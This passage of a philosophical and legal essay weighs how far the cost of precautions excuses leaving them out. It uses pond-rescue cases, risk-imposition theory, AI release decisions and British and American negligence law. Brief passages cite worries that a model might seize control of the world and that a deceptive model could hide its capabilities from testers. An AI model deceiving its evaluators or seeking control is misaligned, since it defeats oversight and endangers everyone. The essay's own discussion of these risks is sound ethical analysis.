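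What the owner must give up can differ greatly between these two stages. Suppose the pond will earn him $10,000 a year and a fence costs $2,000. Before he digs, he can keep every child safe by not digging, which means forgoing income he has never had. He can also dig the pond and pay for a fence out of the first year's income. Once the child is in the water, however, saving the child may mean losing both legs to machinery under the surface.

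A developer that objects to a safety measure before launching its product is like the owner before he digs. The measure mostly deprives it of future gains. Those are real costs, but bearing them doesn't normally leave a developer worse off than if it had never entered the business, unless it has already spent money that it can recover only by launching. If the limit is there to protect people from ruin, there is little reason to apply it at this stage.

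Suppose the stumbler gets up, sees the child sinking, and walks away. It is unclear whether he has killed her or let her die, and so which duty he has broken. Charlotte Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, discusses such cases as "letting oneself do harm". She considers classing them as doing harm, as allowing it, or as something in between, which she calls "dallowing".

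Both of the simpler answers have problems. If the stumbler kills the child by walking away, then on Thomson's view he has to save her even if he will drown. If he merely lets her die, he seems to owe her no more than the passer-by does, but the same would then be true of a man who had thrown her in on purpose.

### Creating a danger and supplying the means

Barry and Øverland avoid this difficulty by distinguishing two sources of responsibility. People have assistance-based responsibilities simply because they are able to help, and contribution-based responsibilities because they contributed to the harm. The passer-by has only an assistance-based responsibility, while the stumbler, the cyclist and the owner also have contribution-based ones.

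Their book on global poverty responds to Singer's argument for helping the poor and to the philosopher Thomas Pogge's argument that rich people are harming the poor by upholding unjust international rules. Barry and Øverland think both arguments go too far. In their view, people ordinarily have to make only moderate sacrifices to help strangers, and rich people often enable harm rather than do it.

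In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) uses the idea of "giving rise to cost" to explain why contributing matters. We imagine the scene without a certain person and ask whether the victim would still have suffered. The child can complain to the stumbler, the cyclist or the owner that she would have stayed on dry land without them, but she would have drowned even if the passer-by had not been there.

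Barry and Øverland say that a person does harm when a complete causal process runs from him to the victim, as when he pushes a boulder down a hill onto someone. He enables harm if he removes an obstacle that would have stopped a boulder already rolling, or if he gives someone else the means to do harm, as a country does when it sells weapons to a dictator who then uses them on his own people. Enablers also give rise to cost, so Barry and Øverland hold them to stricter standards than people who merely allow harm, but typically to less strict standards than people who do harm.

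Fiona Woollard disagrees with Barry and Øverland about when someone does harm. Suppose a boulder is rolling toward Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car would stop it. Bob drives the car away, and the boulder kills Victor. Barry and Øverland say that Bob enabled the death, whoever owned the car. Woollard says that Bob did harm if the car was Victor's, but only allowed it if the car was his own. *What do the affluent owe the global poor, an introduction* (2019) reports her further objections that Barry and Øverland don't define clearly enough which actions are relevant and that they rely too narrowly on whether energy passes from the agent to the victim.

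Barry accepts that ownership matters morally. Taking Victor's car violates his property rights, and Bob gives up more by leaving his own car behind than by leaving Victor's. But he thinks we should be able to tell whether someone did or allowed harm before we make moral judgments about who was entitled to what.

The dispute affects how much someone must give up to prevent harm. Suppose a neighbor's garden fence happens to keep children away from the pond, and she takes it down to sell the wood. Barry and Øverland would say that she enabled the drowning, so she must give up more than a passer-by to save the child. On Woollard's account, she probably only allowed it, because the fence was hers and the child had no claim to it.

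### What forfeiture could mean

It is natural to say that whoever creates a danger can't complain about the cost of removing it. This would be forfeiture, which means losing a permission or protection through one's own conduct. People who say this may have at least four different ideas in mind. The ideas are easy to confuse because all four count against the pond owner, but they have different implications for the stumbler, for people who create a danger together, and for those who only supply the means.

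It seems reasonable to ask the stumbler to give up more than a finger, but that doesn't mean his duty has no limit. Perhaps only people who are asked to help strangers can say that a duty costs too much. The owner would then have no limit to forfeit, since he is clearing up a danger he made. But the stumbler would have no limit either, and would have to give up his life because of a loose paving stone. Barry and Øverland (2014), in *The Implications of Failing to Assist*, say that most people would allow much more harm to an innocent contributor than to an innocent bystander to save the victim, and that many would even allow killing him if he contributed enough. Others, including Michael Otsuka and Jeff McMahan, deny that contributing innocently makes a person liable to any more harm than a bystander.

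Joint creators raise a different problem. In one of Barry's examples, ten people separately tip waste into a river and poison Sally, who lives downstream. Any five loads would have killed her, so removing one polluter would not have saved her, and none of them gives rise to cost on his own. Barry still thinks each is responsible, because each belongs to the group that killed her. We would reject a polluter's excuse that the other nine would have killed her without him.

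Barry does think that such a polluter has a somewhat weaker duty. Suppose Susan, one of the ten, can save two other people only by adding her waste. She may do so if she knows that Sally will die anyway, but not if her load is needed to kill Sally. Avoiding a trip to the town dump would never justify adding it. Keeping her job might, though Barry is unsure, and she would still owe compensation. A developer that expects its rivals to release something equally dangerous is at best in Susan's position. It is also hard to say how this account applies to someone who only supplies the means of harm, since that depends on whether enabling harm is more like doing it or allowing it.

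**The agent lost the limit by choice or fault.** This explanation is more believable for the stumbler, who keeps his limit because he did nothing wrong and could not have avoided the accident. The cyclist loses his because he could have put his phone away. Burri and Christie make a similar point about enforcement. If someone wrongly refuses to meet a moderate duty, others may impose much larger burdens on her, because she could have avoided them by doing her duty. Those burdens must still be necessary and proportionate to the harm they prevent, so nobody may kill an attacker to stop a punch.

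Burri and Christie also apply this to duties of aid. They would allow others to impose the same burdens on a passer-by who culpably refuses to help as on someone who culpably causes the danger. Barry disagrees. He thinks that a person who carelessly knocks someone into a pool has to make very large sacrifices to save them, but that a person who hears what sounds like someone struggling and carelessly fails to look does not. Even so, he would impose more on a very culpable bystander than on an innocent contributor, so the passer-by could have to sacrifice more than the stumbler.

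A person's choices can also affect how much he must sacrifice, even when he is not at fault. Suppose Bob has put most of his retirement savings into a Bugatti, and he can save a child only by diverting a trolley into it. Barry and Øverland agree that he must sacrifice the car. But they think he may refuse to spend the same savings on treatment for a neighbor's dying child. They argue that the cases differ because he exposed the savings to undue risk by putting them into a car. Bashshar Haydar objects with the case of Ali, whose car holds everything he owns because he is fleeing Aleppo. Haydar thinks Ali should receive more compensation than Bob, but that it would be unreasonable to leave Bob with the whole loss. Barry agrees that others should compensate Bob if they can, though perhaps not fully.

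Suppose the pond owner had built a good fence and the child had climbed over it. He would have chosen to run a pond, but he would not have been careless. By analogy with Bob, he might have to sacrifice the fishing business to save her. It is less clear that he would have to sacrifice his legs, because they were never part of the business and he wasn't as imprudent as Bob.

Fault works better than Barry's removal test for the ten polluters, because each of them did something wrong whether or not his load was needed to cause the harm. It also distinguishes a shop that innocently sells the owner a spade, which forfeits nothing, from a country that knowingly arms a dictator, which may forfeit a great deal.

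**Whoever profits must pay.** The owner dug the pond to make money, and it seems unfair that he keeps the money while the child bears the danger. Barry and Øverland recognize that people can acquire responsibilities by benefiting from harmful conduct. They expect these responsibilities to considerably increase what rich people owe the poor, but they don't develop the idea in their book.

If the extra duty comes from profiting, the stumbler owes nothing extra, because he gained nothing. The polluters who saved the most money would owe the most, while one who saved nothing would owe nothing extra, even if his waste was just as poisonous. The spade shop would owe something because it made a sale, even an innocent one. And if the pond lost money, there would apparently still be a limit on how much its owner must sacrifice. Profit seems to justify making someone hand over what he gained, but it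 is a poor reason to make him give up his legs.

A person can also profit from a danger he didn't create, like a man who will save the child only if her parents pay him. Siba Harb and R. J. Leland argue that exploiting people can harm them even when it leaves them better off. Barry replies that such a man doesn't give rise to cost, because the child would be no safer without him. The man acts wrongly, but Barry compares him to a bystander who refuses to help, not to someone who pushed her in.

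**Past failures increase what a person owes.** Barry and Øverland argue that even a passer-by can come to owe more than she did at first. In their example, a bystander called Bill must accept a loss of up to 10 units to save a child. (These units are separate from those in the earlier pond table.) He could throw her a float and lose only 1 unit, but he doesn't. The child then drifts into rough water, where saving her would mean a loss of 15. Someone who had just arrived could refuse. But Bill fell 9 units short of what he had to do, and simply adding those to the original 10 would require him to accept a loss of up to 19, so he has to go in. He is at least partly responsible for the fact that someone must now bear a larger loss than anyone needed to bear before.

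Barry and Øverland think this calculation is too crude. If the first rescue had cost the full 10 units, Bill's shortfall would be zero, and refusing would add nothing to what he owed later. If he could have saved the child by pressing a button at almost no cost, he would later owe only about 20, which they consider much too lenient. Effort should also count, so someone who tried to save the child and failed through no fault of her own doesn't owe more the next time.

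The stumbler owes nothing extra on this account unless he hesitates after the accident. Barry and Øverland think that when five bystanders all refuse to help, others may impose the whole cost of the rescue on one of them, as long as it is no more than all five together were required to bear. That bystander could then seek compensation from the other four. A supplier whose sale was innocent might still owe more if he later learned what the buyer was doing and did nothing.

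Bill's case concerns a child who is already in the water, but the reasoning seems to apply to the pond owner too. He could have spent $2,000 on a fence, and because he didn't, either the child will lose her life or he will lose his legs. The fence was cheap compared with either loss, so his failure to build it should considerably increase what he owes. It is harder to say what he owed on days when no child came near the pond, because a drowning was then only a possibility.

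## A taxi driver and an opening bridge: duties about risk

The owner of an unfenced pond endangers children even if none of them ever falls in. Philosophers call this risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Most safety duties concern risk imposition, since a developer rarely knows that its product will hurt a particular person.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives. The bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car, so you would of course say no.

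The precaution here is to wait, which delays everyone by five minutes. If each person has 50 years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens each life by half a year on average. Scheffler's factor of ten lets the driver count his own five minutes as 50, which is still far too little to justify the jump.

### From the bridge to GPT-5

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release the language model GPT-5. The release would give many millions of people a useful product, but Häggström thought there was some chance that the model would try to take control of the world and perhaps kill everyone. In both cases the possible loss is far larger than the intended gain.

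Häggström concedes that the cases differ in three ways, but he thinks all three give Altman even more reason for restraint than the driver has. The passengers know that their risk is 1%, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. GPT-5 could do far more good than saving someone five minutes, but it could also kill eight billion people rather than four. And the driver asks his passengers for permission, while Altman had asked few people or none.

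That seems right about permission, but the rest is less obvious. A risk that nobody can estimate might be far below 1%, and raising the stakes on both sides doesn't necessarily make a gamble worse. Suppose a model saved everyone in the world five minutes a day for a year, or about 30 hours each. A 1% chance of killing everyone would still make this a terrible trade, because each person would lose half a year of life on average. But with a one-in-a-million chance, the average loss would be only about 26 minutes. How closely the release resembles the jump therefore depends mainly on a probability that nobody knows.

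Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who must convincingly show that a model's risk is small before they release it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report said that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, but that the risks needed further research. This reminds Häggström of the physicists who investigated whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, and their report also called for more work, but the test had gone ahead anyway.

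He doubts that current safety tests could ever meet his standard. Testers can't try every situation a model will encounter, and a model capable of deceiving them could hide what it can do. Testers also have to use the model before anyone knows whether it is safe.

If he is right, another difference between the cases favors the developer. The bridge will come down in five minutes, but a developer might have to wait years for a convincing demonstration of safety. It would then lose much of the product's value, on top of the price of some tests. Häggström still thinks it is wrong to go ahead. He mentions market incentives and the belief that someone else will build the technology anyway only as explanations of what the companies do, and stresses that an explanation is not automatically an excuse.

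### Bans that forbid too much or too little

Thomson's view that personal cost never counts against the duty not to harm is hard to extend to risk, because we first have to decide which risks the duty forbids.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems to obey absolute prohibitions, and describes the problem that risk poses for such prohibitions. If a ban on killing covers only acts that are certain to kill, it permits people to take enormous risks with other people's lives, even to fire a gun at a stranger, since the gun might jam. But if the ban covers every act that might kill, it forbids driving to the supermarket. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War.

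Barrington prefers to multiply the chance of killing people by the number of deaths and round the result. He objects to ignoring any chance below a certain size because we would then be indifferent between a tiny chance of killing one person and the same chance of killing a billion. If we round to the nearest hundredth of a death, a trip to the shops with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone rounds to zero, so the driver may weigh the risk against his convenience. Jumping the bridge exposes three passengers to a 1% risk of death. That makes 0.03 deaths, which does not round to zero, so he must wait even if he loses his job as a result.

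On this proposal, the cost of a precaution counts when the risk is small enough to round to zero, but it can't justify taking a larger risk. Whether cost counts therefore depends on how coarsely we round. Barrington says this depends on the context, but a developer still needs to know whether that includes the cost of the precaution.

### Expected harm

A simpler approach is to drop the ban, multiply each possible harm by its probability, and weigh the result against the cost of the precaution and everyone else's gains and losses.

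This can make cost a strong argument for taking a risk. Suppose the driver's boss will fire him if he waits for the bridge and arrives late. In the invented units from the pond example, a life is worth 60 and a job 3. If jumping has a 1% chance of killing the driver and his three passengers, the expected loss is 2.4 units, 1.8 for the passengers and 0.6 for him. Waiting would lose him 3 units, so by this calculation he ought to jump. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion.

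Even if a job is worth less than a twentieth of a life, a slightly safer jump would raise the same problem. It seems more likely that the calculation goes wrong by treating the passengers' danger as interchangeable with the driver's job. If endangering people is harder to justify than failing to help them, we should multiply the danger to the passengers by some factor before weighing it against the job. Even with a factor of two, the driver should wait. On an ordinary trip, where the chance of a fatal crash might be one in ten million, he could still drive with a factor of 100.

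This would explain why personal cost seems to count for more against a duty not to endanger people than against a duty not to hurt them. The victims' interests may get the same extra weight in both cases, but when the chance of harm is small, the cost has much less to outweigh.

When the possible harm is enormous, the calculation tends toward the opposite extreme. Häggström works out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He takes this figure seriously but doesn't rest his case on it, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny chances by vast losses. Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10<sup>16</sup> people might live in the future. If we count them too, the same risk amounts to ten billion expected deaths. With Bostrom's larger estimates, even a chance of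 10<sup>-30</sup> can amount to trillions of expected deaths. No precaution would then be too expensive, and nobody could reasonably cross a street. Häggström now thinks arguments about AI don't need to invoke future generations, since everyone alive today is at risk.

### A right not to be endangered

A driver who lands the jump has still been reckless. Likewise, OpenAI's release of GPT-5 that month could have been reckless even though no loss of control followed. Joseph Bowen's *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (2022) discusses a purer example, in which a woman plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. She pulls the trigger, the gun doesn't fire, and she never does it again. She seems to have wronged her housemate, even though the housemate slept through it unharmed.

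Bowen suggests that people have a right that others not leave them in a position where they could easily have come to harm. He borrows Timothy Williamson's example of a ball balanced on the tip of a cone, which hasn't fallen but isn't safe, unlike a ball at the bottom of a hole. Bowen rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that risk is itself a harm. Suppose two people get the same electric shock, but one had a 50% chance of getting it and the other had a 25% chance. They seem to have suffered equally, but if risk were an extra harm, the first person would have suffered more.

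On many theories, a right is stronger when breaching it would do more harm. The right not to be tortured, for instance, is stronger than the right not to be slapped. A right against risk would presumably also grow stronger as the harm became more likely. Bowen's version depends less on numerical probability than on whether the harm would happen in a situation very similar to the actual one. This is easy to judge for a partly loaded revolver, but much harder for an AI catastrophe that nobody fully understands.

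The cost of a precaution can help determine whether anyone has a right to it. Bowen says that a person has a right only if what she could lose is weighty enough to place someone else under a duty. He doesn't say what it has to outweigh, but the burden of that duty is an obvious candidate. Your right that the driver wait five minutes burdens him very little, but a right that nobody ever drive near you would burden everyone a great deal, so you probably don't have it. Thomson could accept this and still deny that cost ever justifies breaching a right. A developer could then cite the cost of a precaution to argue that people have no right to it, but not to excuse leaving out a precaution they do have a right to.

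The legal philosopher John Oberdiek also defends a right against risk. According to a review of his work on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, he judges a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have. People who impose risks must take reasonable care to investigate them, within human limits. A developer therefore can't make a risk count as smaller by refusing to look for it, though the cost of investigating may affect how much investigation is reasonable.

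### One person's burden against another's

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare individuals' objections one at a time, so many small objections can't add up to outweigh a large one.

T. M. Scanlon, who developed this theory, considers a principle that allows risky projects if people take a certain level of care. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Risks and impositions*, he says that someone badly injured despite this care has an obvious reason to reject the principle. But people who benefit from the projects could object that a stricter principle would place an "unacceptable constraint on their lives". People can therefore object to the cost of precautions, and their objection can compete with the victim's. The person who started the discussion fears that a majority could then force someone into a dangerous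 moon rocket for national prestige. Scanlon's theory doesn't seem to allow this, since the astronaut would have a much stronger objection than any other single citizen.

The result depends on whether we consider objections before or after we know who gets hurt. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* contrasts judging principles by their outcomes with judging them by each person's prospects. If we look only at outcomes, a passenger who dies can object that she lost her life, which seems to rule out ordinary taxi rides as well as jumping the bridge. Johann Frick therefore judges a principle by each person's prospects, so the less likely a harm is, the weaker anyone's objection to it. A 1% chance of death still gives a passenger a much stronger objection than a five-minute wait does, but a one-in-ten-million chance probably gives her a weaker objection than living without taxis would.

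James Lenman, in *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008), thinks contractualism is in some ways well suited to explaining why we may accept a risk of harms that nobody may inflict on us directly. But he finds it hard to define "directly" without relying on the disputed distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it.

Frick's approach also has trouble with hidden facts. Suppose a drug will kill the one user in a million who has a rare gene. While nobody knows who she is, each user has only a tiny objection. Once a doctor identifies her, her objection becomes overwhelming, although she was in just as much danger before. Suikkanen objects that such views give too much weight to information about identity, and he would count both the harms that occur and the risks people live under. Bastian Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would discount objections only by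 objective chances. If the drug was always going to kill this woman, her objection was presumably never small. Similarly, whether a trained AI model is disposed to turn against people may already be settled. The developer's "1%" would then reflect its own ignorance, and the developer couldn't tell whether people had an overwhelming objection or none.

Dov Waisman (2014), in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual*, makes the comparison of individuals a rule for choosing precautions. A city of five million people is building a bridge with 2,000 workers. Safety netting would cost each resident $2 and cut each worker's chance of falling to his death from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The city would spend $10 million to save one life on average. If it valued a life at $5 million and weighed total costs against total benefits, it would not install the netting. Waisman instead compares one resident's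 $2 with one worker's extra safety, and concludes that the city must install the netting.

Cost matters in two ways under Waisman's rule. A precaution is not required if its burden on each person who pays for it would exceed its benefit to each person at risk, or if it would threaten the long-term survival of the activity. The second limit appears to protect bridge-building as an industry, so a builder couldn't escape the duty just by showing that the precaution would bankrupt it.

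Waisman's rule works well for the netting, because many people share the cost and only a few face the danger. With AI, a few people may bear the cost while many face the danger. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a million. On average it saves 8,000 lives, at $125,000 each. If 500 million customers pay $2 each, Waisman's rule requires the measure. If 1,000 investors pay $1 million each, it doesn't, because no individual's gain in safety is comparable to a loss of $1 million. This comparison doesn't depend on how many people are in danger, which seems a serious defect when everyone is. Barbara Fried, whom Waisman is answering, thinks that nobody can manage risk sensibly without adding up costs and benefits across people.

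### Two percent at a time

In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He thought his own might be as high as 2%. He was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time.

Häggström reads this as the chance of extinction below which Aaronson would not halt AI development. But Aaronson had described a single gamble for an enormous prize, and never offered 2% as an acceptable risk for every new product. Other readers took the 2% for his estimate of the actual danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it wasn't, then separately estimated that the race to build generative AI also had about a 2% chance of playing a central part in human extinction. He thought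 the race was at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

None of these figures includes what a precaution would cost OpenAI. Aaronson weighs the danger to everyone against the benefits to everyone, so delaying those benefits is a loss to third parties. He takes such losses seriously, and thinks that campaigners who made nuclear power ever more expensive in the name of safety forced the world to burn more fossil fuels.

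Häggström declines to name his own limit, saying only that it is far above 10<sup>-30</sup> and far below the current danger, which he puts at tens of percent. He objects to a 2% limit because the risk accumulates. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

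| Number of releases | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% |

The cumulative chance of a catastrophe passes 50% at the 35th release. The taxi driver, who takes a 1% risk with each jump, would pass 50% on his 69th.

The releases may not be independent. Perhaps all the models share a dangerous flaw or none of them does, so the total risk might stay close to 2%. But later models will be more capable, so each release might be riskier than the one before. Whichever is true, a limit on the total risk has to cover the whole series. To keep the total at 2% over 35 independent releases, each could have at most about a one-in-1,730 chance of causing a catastrophe.

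In a developer's case, the small dangers to everyone else add up, whereas in Cullity's row of ponds the passer-by's small sacrifices did. The developer can say every time that the next precaution costs too much for the small risk it removes.

Barrington considers someone who splits one certain killing into many acts, each with a small chance of killing. He suggests allowing people less risk once they have taken some. That would deal with a taxi driver who keeps jumping bridges. It works less well if five companies release seven models each, because no company has taken more than seven of the 35 risks. Someone would have to divide the allowed risk among the companies. A careful company might find that its rivals had already used up its share, and could make Murphy's complaint about unfairness.

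### Asking the passengers

The taxi driver at least asks his passengers first whether he should jump. If all three told him to, they would have little ground to complain afterwards that he had endangered them.

A developer can't get permission from everyone in this way. Häggström cites Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that the medical term "informed consent" should be used only when each individual can opt out. But if everyone affected had a veto, a single refusal could stop any large project, and Häggström accepts that technological progress would then stop. Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, cars or the Internet.

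Häggström infers that consent to advanced AI would have to be collective. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, but he saw nothing like that in 2025. Going ahead without democratic consent seems unjust to him even if no catastrophe follows, because the companies' plans would transform work and the rest of society.

Such a vote probably wouldn't reduce the precautions a developer owes. Someone who gets into a taxi accepts the ordinary dangers of traffic, but doesn't agree that the driver may neglect his brakes. Waisman similarly assumes that his bridge workers accept only the risk that remains after the city has taken all reasonable precautions. Their acceptance therefore can't help decide which precautions are reasonable. A general vote in favor of advanced AI would presumably work the same way.

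Voters could also approve a particular level of risk, for example a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe in return for getting new medical treatments sooner. A developer that met this standard would have a fairly good answer to anyone who wanted it to spend more, but that answer would rest on the public's acceptance of the risk, not on the developer's costs. Voters might also insist on more safety than the developer would otherwise owe. And a vote in the United States could not give consent for people in other countries, just as the passengers could not give it for the ship's crew.

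## A coal mine, a cricket ground and a burning tree: how courts weigh the cost of precautions

Judges, unlike philosophers, have to decide how expensive a precaution must be before someone may omit it, because each injured person either gets damages or doesn't. Their decisions don't settle what is morally right, and judges sometimes prefer a rule because it is easy to apply. But they have considered actual roof props, fences and fires, and they have taken cost into account in several different ways.

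### A roadway in a coal mine

The side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. It gave way along a "glassy slant", a smooth flaw hidden in the rock, and no timber was holding it up. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the public body that ran Britain's mines.

A 1911 statute required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every such roadway. An owner who had failed to do this could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable", according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr.

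In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Board argued that shoring up every roadway in its mines would be too expensive. But it only had to shore up the roadways that needed it, and it lost because it had never compared the cost of doing so with the danger of leaving them unsupported.

Lord Justice Asquith said in *Edwards* that an owner should weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out the precaution only if the sacrifice is so grossly disproportionate that the risk is insignificant beside it. Suppose new props cost £1,000 and would prevent injuries worth £800 on average. The props cost more than they save, but not grossly more, so the owner has to buy them.

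Asquith also expected the owner to make this calculation before any accident. Under his test, a developer would have to show that the particular measure it skipped would have cost far more than the risk justified. Arguing that safety work in general is ruinously expensive would not be enough, and an estimate made only after someone got hurt would be less convincing. The test puts the burden of proof on whoever runs the dangerous activity, which is where Häggström wants it for AI.

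### A cricket ground in Manchester

On 9 August 1947, Bessie Stone was standing outside her house in Cheetham Hill when a cricket ball hit her. A batsman had driven it nearly 100 yards, over a fence whose top stood 17 feet above the pitch. The club had played there since about 1864, and witnesses could establish only about six occasions in 38 years when a ball had reached the road. Stone sued for negligence and lost in *Bolton v Stone* (1951). The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed that a reasonable club could have left the fence as it was.

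Lord Reid thought the case was close to the borderline. The club could foresee that a ball might hit someone, but he didn't think that alone made it negligent. He asked whether the risk was so small that a reasonable person, thinking about safety, would have thought it right to do nothing. He considered how likely a ball was to hit someone and how badly it could hurt them, but he did not think it right to consider how difficult it would be to remove the danger. In his view, if a club could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all.

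On this view, a pond owner who couldn't afford a fence would have to do without a pond. Lord Reid's test resembles Barrington's proposal to round small expected harms to zero, since both set a level of risk above which cost doesn't excuse leaving out a precaution. It also has the same weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as substantial.

Below that level, expense can matter. Lord Reid returned to the point in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), a decision of the Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Australia. A ship's engineers had carelessly let furnace oil overflow into Sydney Harbour. Two days later the oil caught fire, probably because hot metal from welding had fallen on something floating in it, and the fire badly damaged two other ships. Such oil is very hard to ignite on water, and the trial judge thought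 the chance of a fire was remote. Lord Reid nevertheless held that a reasonable person would neglect even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of eliminating it. The engineers had no such reason, since the spill wasted valuable oil.

Later English judges have not excluded cost as firmly as Lord Reid did in *Bolton*. In *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020), a cricket ball struck a woman in the eye as she walked through Battersea Park. The High Court judge read *Bolton* as requiring courts to consider the chance of an accident, its likely seriousness and the measures available to avoid it. He also quoted a leading textbook that includes the cost of precautions among the factors courts must weigh. The council won because anyone on the path could see that adults were playing cricket, so a warning sign was unnecessary.

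The High Court also discussed the Compensation Act 2006, which lets judges consider whether a precaution might prevent a "desirable activity" from taking place. This argument differs from one about the club's own expense, because third parties such as players and spectators also lose something if a cricket ground closes.

The law also has ways other than negligence to make people pay for the harm their activities cause. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), balls kept landing in the gardens of houses beside a village cricket ground. The Court of Appeal held the club liable but refused to stop the matches, so the club could go on playing if it paid for the harm. Lord Radcliffe had seen nothing unfair in making the Cheetham club compensate Stone, but he ruled against her because he thought negligence law was about culpable conduct, and he couldn't find any.

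### A burning tree in Western Australia

In February 1961, lightning struck a 100-foot redgum tree on Allan Goldman's land and set it alight 84 feet above the ground. He cleared the area around it, sprayed the surroundings with water and had the tree cut down the next day. He then left the fire to burn out. On 1 March the wind rose, the temperature reached 105°F, and the fire spread to his neighbors' properties.

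In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), the Privy Council held Goldman liable for the damage caused when a fire spread from a tree on his land. He had not started the fire, but he knew about it, could foresee that it might spread, and could have put it out with water soon after the tree came down. The judges added that the law should make allowances for someone who has had a danger "thrust upon him" through no fault of his own. Such a person might be poor, physically weak, or much less wealthy than the neighbor whose property is in danger, so he has to do only what is reasonable in his own circumstances. This didn't help Goldman, because water was cheap and he was able to spray it.

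Cost enters these cases in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a firebreak costs $20,000. A court can compare that sum with the damage the firebreak would prevent, and the result is the same whether a bank or a struggling farmer owns the land. But the farmer might also argue that he has only $5,000. This personal plea is the legal counterpart of the passer-by's claim that she may keep her legs, and *Goldman* allows it when a landowner faces a danger he did not create.

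People who create a danger generally can't plead that they lacked the money to prevent it. A factory owner who saves money on brakes for his delivery vans has no defence in being nearly bankrupt. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies the same principle under Asquith's test. Its guidance on assessing the cost of a measure excludes the employer's ability to afford it and the financial viability of a particular project.

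This matches many people's judgment that the passer-by at the pond may refuse a ruinous loss, but the person who made the danger has much less right to. The explanation in *Goldman* also resembles the view that people forfeit the limit on what they must sacrifice through choice or fault, since the judges stressed that the occupier had neither sought nor caused his predicament. On that reasoning, the stumbler at the pond might still be able to plead his circumstances. The distinction may therefore depend on whether someone is responsible for a danger, which is slightly different from whether they made it or found it.

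A frontier developer chooses to train its models, so it can't plead limited means under *Goldman*, even if it is a small company. A cloud company that discovers a model stolen from someone else running on its servers is in a position more like Goldman's. It would have to take reasonable steps to shut the model down, but a court might not expect it to bankrupt itself doing so.

### The landslip at Burrow Mump

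The National Trust, a British conservation charity, owned a steep hill called Burrow Mump, from which soil sometimes fell onto the houses below. E-Law Resources' *Leakey & Ors v National Trust* reports that the Trust had known of the danger since 1968 but did nothing because its lawyers had advised that it wasn't liable for natural landslips. In 1976 a large crack opened in the bank above Mrs Leakey's house. She offered to pay half the cost of making the bank safe, but the Trust refused. The bank gave way a few weeks later.

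In *Leakey v The National Trust* (1979), the Court of Appeal held the Trust liable. Lord Justice Megaw confirmed that an occupier's means count where removing a natural danger would be expensive, and asked what "the particular man – not the average man" could do. But he allowed only a broad assessment of those means, so a court shouldn't spend days going through the occupier's accounts.

Megaw also thought that the neighbor's resources might be relevant, since she might be able to put up a barrier on her own land or contribute to the work on the landowner's. This doesn't fit the idea of a personal prerogative perfectly, because a prerogative doesn't depend on what the other person can afford. Megaw was also asking which of the two could more easily deal with a danger that neither had created.

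Another difficulty is that a danger can start to look like the owner's own if he leaves it alone for long enough. The Trust had eight years to act. Barry and Øverland would probably say that those years increased what it owed, as Bill's failure to throw the float increased what he owed to the child. But Megaw still treated the Trust as an occupier with a natural hazard, and did not suggest that it had lost the right to have its means considered.

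A later dispute involved both kinds of defendant. The building company Barratt Homes bought land from Rochdale council and was said to have negligently filled in a drainage culvert while preparing it for houses. The houses then flooded. According to Estates Gazette's *Lambert and Others v Barratt Homes Ltd and Another*, the council was not responsible for the cause but had to cooperate in a solution that involved building drainage on land it had kept. The Court of Appeal left open whether the council had to carry out the works itself, whereas Barratt's responsibility would not have been limited in this way.

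### A barge in New York harbor

American law's famous formula for weighing the cost of precautions comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of some barges in New York harbor. One barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. It sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee employed by its owner to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save the barge.

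Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner was partly at fault. He said that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the size *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

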